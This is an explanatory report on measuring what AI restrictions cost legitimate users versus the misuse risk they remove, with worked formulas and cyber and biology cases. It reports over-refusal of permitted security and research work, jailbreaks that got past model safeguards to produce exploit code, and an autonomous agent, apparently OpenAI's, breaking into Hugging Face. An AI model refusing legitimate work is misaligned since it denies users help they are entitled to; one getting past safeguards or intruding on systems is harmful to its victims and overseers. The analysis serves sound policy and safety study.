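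The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack, and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs.

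The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call the two sets of requests equivalent in meaning but did not match them one to one, so students may have used such words more often in riskier tasks.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a claim. This comparison has the same weakness, but when the researchers reworded the requests to remove the claim of permission, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests with such claims because attackers make them too. Campbell (2026) reports in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that the models helped somewhat more often when a defender described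 damage already under way.

The automated count is rough. It treated any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, although a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well include those words. When three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with the program's 50%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper limits. That does not quite follow, because the 200 answers cannot have been typical of the full set, of which the program flagged only 12.2%. The agreement figures imply that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals, and that about five of the 100 unflagged ones were. If those proportions held across the full set, the errors would roughly cancel and the overall rate would still be about 12%. The rates for individual tasks are less certain.

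The study also counts refusals without measuring how much they set the teams back. A student who rewords a refused question and gets an answer loses a minute, but the same delay matters more during a real attack. An automated agent may abandon the task after a refusal, perhaps without telling anyone.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Fable 5 was one of those models, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which they ran on the company's own machines, and finished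 in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face's loss was therefore the delay before it switched, for which it has published no figure. It also says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Other victims could lose much more. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and that most organisations lack the expertise to switch during a crisis. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback. Those records would also give developers better data than a student competition can.

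### Scientists

A scientist can lose a model's help because it refuses the work, or because it becomes unavailable before anyone can repeat the study. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One task, designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenom. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and agent software. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself declined 4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's filter blocked 40%.

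Many of the tasks involve sensitive subjects such as viruses and toxins, so these figures do not apply to biology as a whole and reflect a virologist's experience better than an ecologist's. Wintermute and colleagues say that the tasks are not perfectly safe and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

The loss also depends on which other models the scientist can use. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A third of the requests concerned especially dangerous pathogens or toxins, so a low refusal rate is not always a good sign. But a biologist whose usual model refuses almost all of these requests may find another that rarely refuses them. The loss is then the difference in quality between the two models, plus the time and money spent switching. It is much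 larger if the biologist's employer allows only one supplier.

Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop a chain of automated work. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, the chain fails about 40% of the time. A per-request refusal rate can therefore make the loss look small even when many projects never finish.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. For about 42% of these mentions, the company had retired the model by publication or would do so within two years. Once a hosted model is retired, other scientists can read the paper and its data but cannot rerun the experiment.

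The loss is smaller than 42% suggests, because many of these studies would have been hard to repeat anyway. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services and reproduced only two, both in part. Most of the obstacles were ordinary, such as missing files and poor documentation. That result comes from software engineering and may not carry over to medicine, but in either field, retiring a model destroys reproducibility only for studies that were reproducible to begin with. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat for years, and storing a copy of the weights with the paper.

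### Outside safety testers

Independent researchers test models for dangerous abilities, bias and weak safeguards. When they lose access to a model, they can no longer repeat a disputed measurement, check whether a fix worked or compare the model directly with its successor. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants it tested went offline together a month after the measurements, so half of its ranking could no longer be checked on the same service. A determined reviewer could still run one of the four, Google's Gemma 3, elsewhere because its weights are public.

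The June suspension also prevented outsiders from checking the reason for it. Anthropic said the government had told it of a possible narrow jailbreak, but independent testers could not try the jailbreak while Fable 5 was switched off.

When outside testers lose access to a withdrawn model, the main losers are the people who would have relied on their results, including other developers, governments and customers deciding whether to use the model again. These people may number in the thousands even if only a dozen testers lose access. A developer can avoid most of this loss by letting a few outside testers keep using the model under supervision, if the reason for the withdrawal allows it.

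### Common mistakes in counting

The number of complaints does not measure how many people were harmed. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports figures from Ookla, whose Downdetector service collects fault reports from users. Days of serious disruption at four major AI services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counts a day as serious when a service receives more than ten times its usual number of reports. A service that normally receives few reports therefore reaches the threshold more easily, and the number of serious days does not measure how many people lost work. The developer's own logs are a better starting point because they record which accounts had been using the model and what they did once it was unavailable.

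Complaints also leave out users who quit without complaining. Anthropic's share of traffic on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in late June, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), while Z.AI's GLM models reached 6.7%. The suspension was probably not the only cause. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 during the suspension at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and Anthropic's share had been only 19.1% before Fable 5 came out.

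Later surveys miss customers who have left, so the remaining users look more satisfied than the original group was. A developer can include those customers by following everyone who was using the model before the restriction and comparing them with similar unaffected users, as Hua did. Leaving does not prove a large loss, since some customers may be happier with their new model.

Averages can hide a loss that falls on one profession. If security workers send 1% of all requests, and a classifier blocks half of theirs and no one else's, the overall block rate is only 0.5%. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes complaints that Fable 5 refused all questions about cybersecurity and redirected users to weaker models. Hua found little change among programmers in general, but that finding would not reveal a loss concentrated in one profession.

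Developers often do not know a user's profession, but they can group requests by subject and review a sample of the blocked ones by hand to estimate how many were legitimate. They can also ask professional bodies to survey their members, which would reach people who have stopped using the model.

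## Estimating the risk of leaving a capability available

An attacker who loses access to one model may be able to switch quickly to another and do the same work. To know how much harm a restriction would prevent, a developer therefore has to estimate the model's marginal risk, which is the harm attackers could do with it beyond what they could do without it.

### The calculation

For one kind of attack, the estimate is a subtraction:

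marginal risk = (N₁ × q₁ × D₁) − (N₀ × q₀ × D₀)

N is the number of attempts in a year, q is the share that succeed, and D is the average damage from a success. The first bracket is for the case where the model is available, and the second is for the case where it isn't and attackers use the next-best tool.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small hospitals with existing tools. If 2% succeed and each success causes $500,000 of damage, the damage totals $10 million a year. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the total to $22.5 million. The marginal risk is the difference, $12.5 million a year. Attributing the full $22.5 million to the model would nearly double the estimate. A restriction would prevent less than $12.5 million of damage if some attackers found a way around it.

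Developers rarely know any of these numbers well. They can test what a model can do, but they have to judge how that ability would change the number of attacks and their success rate.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also asks companies to weigh the benefits to defenders, who use the same skills as attackers. A developer can count the attacks that defenders prevent either as a reduction in risk or as part of what users lose under a restriction. Counting them twice would make a restriction look worse than it is.

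### Comparing one model with others

The basic test is to give the same task to weaker models, rival models and ordinary tools, and see what only the model in question can do. In cybersecurity, ordinary tools include automatic scanners and public collections of *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Every model should get the same instructions, number of attempts and budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and caps how much text it can process per attempt. Testers should also record the cost, time and human help involved, because one model that succeeds may be much more useful to an attacker than another.

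The estimate depends heavily on what the developer compares its model with. The baseline might be the tools that existed before advanced AI, today's open-weight models, or everything now on the market. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. A rival's hosted model is a doubtful substitute, since the rival may block the same task or later withdraw the model. An open-weight model is a much more reliable substitute because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

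Anthropic already uses marginal risk to decide what Fable 5 should do. It wants to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. It sees a benefit in Fable 5 finding and fixing flaws that many models can find, although the safety margin still blocks much of this work.

### The Amazon report on Fable 5

The dispute behind the June suspension was largely about marginal risk. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same work on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Anthropic also tested whether eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code, and all eight could.

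If these results are right, the marginal risk of what Fable 5 produced was close to zero. The Kimi result is the most persuasive, since attackers could have kept using that model even if every American company had withdrawn its own. But Anthropic published no success rates, times or costs with the comparison, so Fable 5 may have found the flaws faster or more reliably. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the outcome.

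Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and reached a similar view. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris calls the behaviour ordinary defensive work that no developer could remove without making the model worse at defence. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and they did several steps by hand. An attacker can look up known flaws, and planted ones show a model's skill without exposing any real system. Anthropic had given Moussouris the report, but Moussouris said in a passage from The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying for the opinion. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so other experts could not check this account.

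The government had serious reason to worry about what else the bypass might unlock. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* repeats Anthropic's figures from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time and Fable 5 scored zero. Because the two share an underlying model, a bypass that completely removed Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the bypass minor at most, but also cites a claim that the National Security Agency had seen Mythos break into classified systems within hours. Officials who believed that claim had reason to ask for more than a comparison of one set of outputs.

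Anthropic's comparison measured what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but the government needed to know what a determined attacker could obtain with the same technique or a variation on it. The first estimate is near zero, and the upper limit of the second is near Mythos 5's capability. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the jailbreak's severity was still contested two weeks after the order. It quotes the administration's description of the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter essay, gives the administration some benefit of the doubt because the information was urgent and Amazon, if anything, might be expected to favour Anthropic. It also considers it very plausible that Fable 5 was much less dangerous than many open-weight models.

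Later evidence mostly supports the lower estimate. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos 5. It also says the Commerce Department's own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But this account of CAISI's opinion is second-hand, and Anthropic is an interested party.

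The nonprofit FAR.AI provided a more independent check in July. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. The attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. Finding one cost about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. By then, Anthropic had added a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique, so the result does not fully apply to the version that had worried the government.

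The safeguards were also weaker against specialists. CNAS notes, citing Anthropic's documentation, that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer autonomous tasks. The Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable 5 had given attackers anything new, but it was a good reason to test variations on the technique immediately. A published independent test of those variations would be more useful than any opinion about the report.

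### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed a common scale when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft soon afterwards. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. It uses four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
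- *Breadth* is the number of different attacks it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The Frontier Model Forum has since published version 1.0 of a very similar framework, with slightly different criteria names. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each criterion from zero to three. The first two criteria measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

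Two invented cases show how the scoring works. In the first, a prompt that anyone can copy from a forum gets a model to find one well-known flaw, which free scanners also find. In the second, a well-funded laboratory spends months developing a technique that makes a model find unknown flaws and write malicious software as well as it could without safeguards. Even a novice could use the finished technique, but the laboratory keeps it secret.

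| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Forum prompt | Secret technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Requires great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 | 0 |

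Adding the scores gives the forum prompt six points out of 12, which is misleading because the prompt helps nobody. Both frameworks avoid this problem by giving capability gain priority, so a jailbreak that provides no gain gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. The secret technique gets nine points while hardly anyone can use it, and 12 if someone posts it online, because its discoverability score rises to three.

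Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if it reveals a dangerous new flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a simple database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

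The baseline also changes over time. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic's draft treats a jailbreak that revealed the flaw then as serious, but treats one that reveals it today as CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon bypass would probably also be CJS-0. That rating would favor Anthropic, which proposed the scale after the dispute. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale controlled by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and says it would be better for an established security body such as OWASP to run it.

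Resilient Cyber also says that a scale for rating jailbreaks could repeat a weakness of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from zero to ten without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. The same jailbreak does far more damage in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

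CNAS's proposal partly deals with this through a criterion called *depth*, which is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then try them on models from across the industry. Such testing would have addressed the government's main uncertainty in June. A severity level still doesn't account for how many attackers would use the jailbreak or what damage they would do, so a developer cannot compare it directly with users' losses.

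### How the risk changes with time

The marginal risk of a hosted model falls as open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

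*Open-weight models*, a newer analysis by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. The two groups use different tests, so the difference between their estimates does not show that the gap has grown. For capabilities in general, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in 2026. Public tests may understate the lag. The earlier *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

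At the current lag, keeping a new cyber capability away from the public delays attackers by roughly half a year. A developer would greatly overstate a restriction's benefit by assuming it prevents the same amount of harm every month for two years. But a sudden advance could take longer to copy. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and does not claim that open-weight models will match them on the usual schedule. CAISI found GLM-5.2 less capable in cybersecurity than Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, is also well behind the leading American models.

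Defenders can use the delay to repair their systems. Two months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain critical infrastructure so that they could find and patch flaws, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Once users install a repair, the old flaw is of little use to attackers. Until then, the risk from that flaw can rise, because attackers can use the public repair to locate it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox repairs that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

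Attackers also get better at jailbreaking, so a good test result can become outdated within weeks. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak of its defences in more than 1,700 hours. The next month, AISI developed a much stronger attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak has since been found even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood FAR.AI's tests.

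Many defenders cannot adapt as quickly as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. A developer should therefore repeat its estimate after each major open-weight release and each new method of attack, and allow for how slowly some potential victims install security fixes.

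### When other models offer the same capability

Developers often argue that restricting their model is pointless because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is true when the substitute is easy to get, equally good and no more expensive. FAR.AI's results show that an attacker might easily find one. Someone refused by Fable 5 could switch to a model whose safeguards cost $58 to break.

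Judging a model by its marginal risk fails when every developer does it. Suppose three companies offer models that can all help with the same attack, which causes $30 million of damage a year. If one company blocks the attack, criminals move to the other two models and the damage stays the same. Each company can correctly calculate that its own marginal risk is zero, yet if all three blocked the attack, the damage might fall by most of the $30 million. Preventing that damage requires a rule that covers all three companies, such as a common minimum standard for safeguards. A government order against one company's model would still leave criminals the other two.

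If the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 can do everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, attackers would still have access to that capability even if the developers of hosted models all agreed to restrict it. The argument from substitutes is therefore stronger in the Amazon case than in a case where all the substitutes are hosted.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide a growing risk. If each release adds 10% to the expected damage, the damage is about 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although no single increase looks large. Bengio and colleagues warned about this accumulation. A developer can guard against it by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, and reporting both results.

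The argument also fails when a model does a familiar job much faster or on a much larger scale. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model that completed it would be doing nothing new, but an attacker could run a hundred copies at once. The number of attempts in the formula, and with it the total damage, could then rise a hundredfold even if the success rate and the damage per success stayed the same.

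A test that records only whether each model can do a task will miss this. AISI therefore reports costs too. A long run of the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Anthropic's draft scale counts greatly speeding up expert work as a capability gain, but reviewers can score this only if testers have measured time and cost. Because Haiku 4.5 succeeded, Fable 5 probably did not offer attackers a cheaper way to produce the single demonstration in the Amazon case. To judge whether it made finding the flaws cheaper, reviewers would need Anthropic to publish the cost per flaw for each model.

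## Comparing the costs and the risk, with worked numbers

A developer can compare what a restriction costs with the risk it removes by expressing both in dollars per week. This takes five estimates:

- V is what the model is worth to legitimate users, above their best alternative.
- f is the share of that value the restriction takes away.
- p is the chance of a serious misuse that could not happen without this model.
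- H is the harm such a misuse would do.
- r is the share of the risk the restriction removes.

V comes from the estimate of users' losses, and p from the estimate of marginal risk.

### The rule

Without a restriction, the model's net benefit is V − pH a week. With one, users keep (1 − f)V, and the expected harm falls to (1 − r)pH. Users may also have to pay to switch to another model. If those costs total S and the restriction lasts T weeks, they come to S/T a week. Comparing the two net benefits shows that the restriction is worthwhile when:

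r × p × H > f × V + S/T

The left side is the expected harm removed, and the right side is the cost to legitimate users. If several restrictions pass, the developer should choose the one with the largest difference between the two sides.

The number f is a share of value, which can be much smaller than the share of requests blocked. If a classifier blocks 10% of requests but an older model answers most of them almost as well, f may be only 1% or 2%. Switching costs matter most for short restrictions. Switching costs of $30 million add $15 million a week to the cost of a two-week restriction, but less than $600,000 a week to the cost of one that lasts a year.

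### An invented example

Suppose a model is worth $50 million a week to its users, and a serious misuse would cause $100 billion of harm. If the chance of such a misuse is 1 in 10,000 a week, or roughly 1 in 190 a year, the expected harm is $10 million a week. These numbers are invented, and switching costs are set to zero for simplicity.

A classifier that costs users 5% of the model's value and removes 90% of the risk prevents $9 million of expected harm for $2.5 million. A full shutdown prevents the whole $10 million but costs $50 million. The developer should therefore use the classifier and leave the model running. If a serious misuse would do only $10 billion of harm, the classifier also costs more than it saves, because it prevents $900,000 of expected harm for the same $2.5 million.

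With H back at $100 billion, the best choice depends on p:

| Weekly chance of serious misuse | Expected harm per week | Net gain from the classifier | Net gain from a shutdown | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | −$1.6 million | −$49 million | No restriction |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $6.5 million | −$40 million | Classifier |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $87.5 million | $50 million | Classifier |
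| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $897.5 million | $950 million | Shutdown |

The classifier becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 1 in 36,000. A shutdown is better than no restriction above 1 in 2,000, but better than the classifier only above about 1 in 210. At 1 in 210, the 10% of the risk that gets past the classifier amounts to $47.5 million a week, which equals the extra cost of the shutdown. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, someone who compared a shutdown only with doing nothing would choose the shutdown and lose $37.5 million a week relative to using the classifier.

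The result also depends heavily on r. If the classifier in the example removed only 50% of the risk, a shutdown would beat it at about 1 in 1,050 instead of 1 in 210. In another of the invented scenarios by O'Brien and colleagues, a powerful model leaks from one company, and people use it to devise attacks on a second company's filters faster than that company can repair them. The second company considers keeping the service running for approved customers, but withdraws the model completely because it decides that attackers could break into those accounts.

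Developers can overestimate r if they ignore traffic that never reaches the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such gap, which lasted eleven months. If a classifier stops 90% of the dangerous requests it screens, but a tenth of all traffic bypasses it, r is 81% when attackers are spread evenly across the traffic and may be close to zero when they know where the gap is.

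Anthropic faced a similar choice over biology when it released Fable 5. Its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. With the invented numbers, an eight-week delay would cost users $400 million, while a block that removed 5% of the model's value would cost them $20 million over the same period.

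In August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, which lowered f considerably. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether r also fell.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic doubted that blocking every dual-use request in biology would do society more good than harm, since this could slow useful research. That doubt is consistent with what it did in June, because the strongest model in the February report, Claude Opus 4.6, was less capable, so p was lower and the same block would have prevented less harm.

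### When nobody knows p

Suppose the developer thinks p is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,700, nearly four times the middle value. The developer should use the average because expected harm is proportional to p. At that value, the classifier gains about $31 million a week, and a shutdown loses $13 million.

Running the classifier when p is really 1 in 100,000 wastes $1.6 million a week, but leaving it off when p is really 1 in 1,000 forgoes $87.5 million. Because the second mistake costs so much more, a cheap restriction is a good bet even when p is very uncertain. A shutdown is not the best choice anywhere in this range.

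Real estimates can be even less certain. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through Anthropic's August 2026 estimate for new biological weapons worse than COVID-19. Anthropic put the chance that a given hostile group attempts to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz quotes an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

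The upper end is 400 times the lower. If the harm were $20 trillion, the expected harm would be between $1.9 million and $770 million a week. With V, f and r as in the example, the developer should impose no restriction at the lower end, use the classifier in the middle and shut the model down at the upper end. These odds also describe the total risk of catastrophe, only part of which depends on any one model. So the developer cannot decide by the rule alone when the estimates vary this much.

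A better classifier may help more than a better estimate of the risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI enables many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That is an expected loss of about $100 billion a year, or $1.9 billion a week. If a classifier removed 90% of that risk, $190 million a week would remain, and the model in the example should be shut down. If it removed 99%, $19 million a week would remain, and the model could stay on.

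### Catastrophes and people who are not customers

H is an average, and a few extreme cases can dominate it. If 90% of serious misuses do $10 billion of harm, 9% do $100 billion and 1% do $10 trillion, the average is $118 billion. The rarest cases account for about 85% of that. A developer who planned for the typical $10 billion case would reject the classifier in the example, even though it is well worth having.

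Errors in reasoning have a similar effect on p. If there is a 1% chance that the true probability is 1 in 100 rather than the estimated 1 in 10,000, the expected probability roughly doubles. Anthropic's estimate is vulnerable to such errors because it multiplies several small probabilities. Mowshowitz distrusts estimates made this way, and points out that Anthropic thinks the first step, a serious attempt, is probably already happening somewhere.

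The rule does not work for human extinction, because if H is large enough, even a tiny p justifies shutting down any model, and a developer could defend almost any restriction by imagining a worse disaster. A developer can instead set a maximum acceptable probability for the worst outcomes and compare costs only among the options that stay below it. In the example, the classifier leaves a weekly risk of 1 in 100,000, so it would be acceptable if the maximum were 1 in 50,000. If p were 1 in 1,000, the classifier would leave a risk of 1 in 10,000 and be unacceptable, even though it has the larger net gain. The developer would then have to improve the classifier or shut the model down.

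The rule also does not account for who gains and who loses. A model's users chose it and benefit from it, but the victims of an epidemic may never have heard of the model. A developer could weight harm to outsiders more heavily. Doubling H in the example makes the classifier look much better but still does not justify a shutdown, which would cost $50 million and prevent only $20 million of weighted harm.

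Restrictions can also harm people who are not customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in certain industries. A patient could also go without a drug that a researcher would have developed with access to the model. V should therefore include benefits that reach people through the model's users, although these are much harder to estimate than a programmer's saved time.

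### The developer's interest in its own estimates

The classifier in the example prevents 3.6 times as much expected harm as it costs. A developer who understated p by a factor of four would wrongly reject it. Outsiders would have trouble proving bias, because honest estimates of p differ by far more than a factor of four.

A restriction costs the developer revenue, while other people bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so the developer usually has an incentive to estimate p too low. It may have the opposite incentive when a restriction affects few paying customers, because wrongly blocking a few thousand researchers hardly affects revenue, whereas one well-publicised misuse could damage the whole company.

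METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers the automation of research. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from this automation was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and criticised the rigour of the analysis. The review gave readers less reason to trust Anthropic's estimate, though it did not show that the risk was high.

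In the same report, Anthropic judged that its continued development and release of models passed a cost-benefit test for society. Its case relied partly on the good it could do as a leading company, for example by developing safety methods that others adopt and by advising governments. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these claims but says the company obviously cannot be objective about them. They are also a poor basis for decisions about restrictions, because if staying in the lead counts as a large benefit to society, it can justify nearly any release that helps the company do so.

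Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has some safeguards against bias. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve each risk report. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, must approve it too. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers models that pass a very high threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can request a review in other cases, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

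A developer could make bias easier to detect by publishing its ranges for p, H and r as well as its conclusion. Readers could then see which estimate the decision depends on, and substitute their own. Some figures would help attackers, but a broad range for p or H rarely would.

### The value of waiting

Restricting access first and investigating afterwards may be better, because a developer can switch a hosted model back on but can't undo an epidemic. This depends on how likely the danger is and how quickly the developer can learn more.

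Suppose somebody reports a jailbreak that gets past every filter, so that only a shutdown would help. There is a 10% chance that it is serious, in which case p is 1 in 500 a week, and a 90% chance that it adds no risk. A repair will take ten weeks, but one week of testing will show which case is true. With V and H as before, the developer has four options:

| Option | Expected cost over ten weeks |
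|---|---|
| Leave the model on throughout | $200 million |
| Shut it down throughout | $500 million |
| Shut it down for the week of testing, then restore it if the jailbreak is harmless | $95 million |
| Leave it on for the week of testing, then shut it down if the jailbreak is serious | $65 million |

Shutting the model down for one week to test the jailbreak, then deciding what to do, is much better than doing nothing, whereas a ten-week shutdown is much worse. Most of the benefit comes from the testing. Leaving the model on during the test is cheaper still, because a week's shutdown costs $50 million and prevents only $20 million of expected harm. Shutting down first is better only if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 25%.

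A restriction is not fully reversible either, because some of users' losses remain after access returns. If a shutdown causes $30 million of switching costs, shutting down first makes sense only when the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds about 35%.

Some people argue that hosted models need less caution because their developers can withdraw them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 safety policy, expects small-scale misuse to occur and come to light before large-scale misuse does. This is reasonable for online fraud, where a developer can watch the number of cases grow, but much less reassuring for a biological attack, where the first visible sign may be the catastrophe itself.

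Keeping a model available can also have effects that its developer cannot reverse, even if no attack occurs. Other companies may use its answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation, and withdrawing the original does not affect those models. As Mowshowitz explains, they may share the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

A temporary restriction is useful only if the developer uses the time to learn something. OpenAI did so with its own research systems after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It cut the systems' access to tools that could reach the internet, and says it restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly. It then examined each research task, and some could resume only after further changes. Restoring access in stages can reduce f before the developer finishes investigating.

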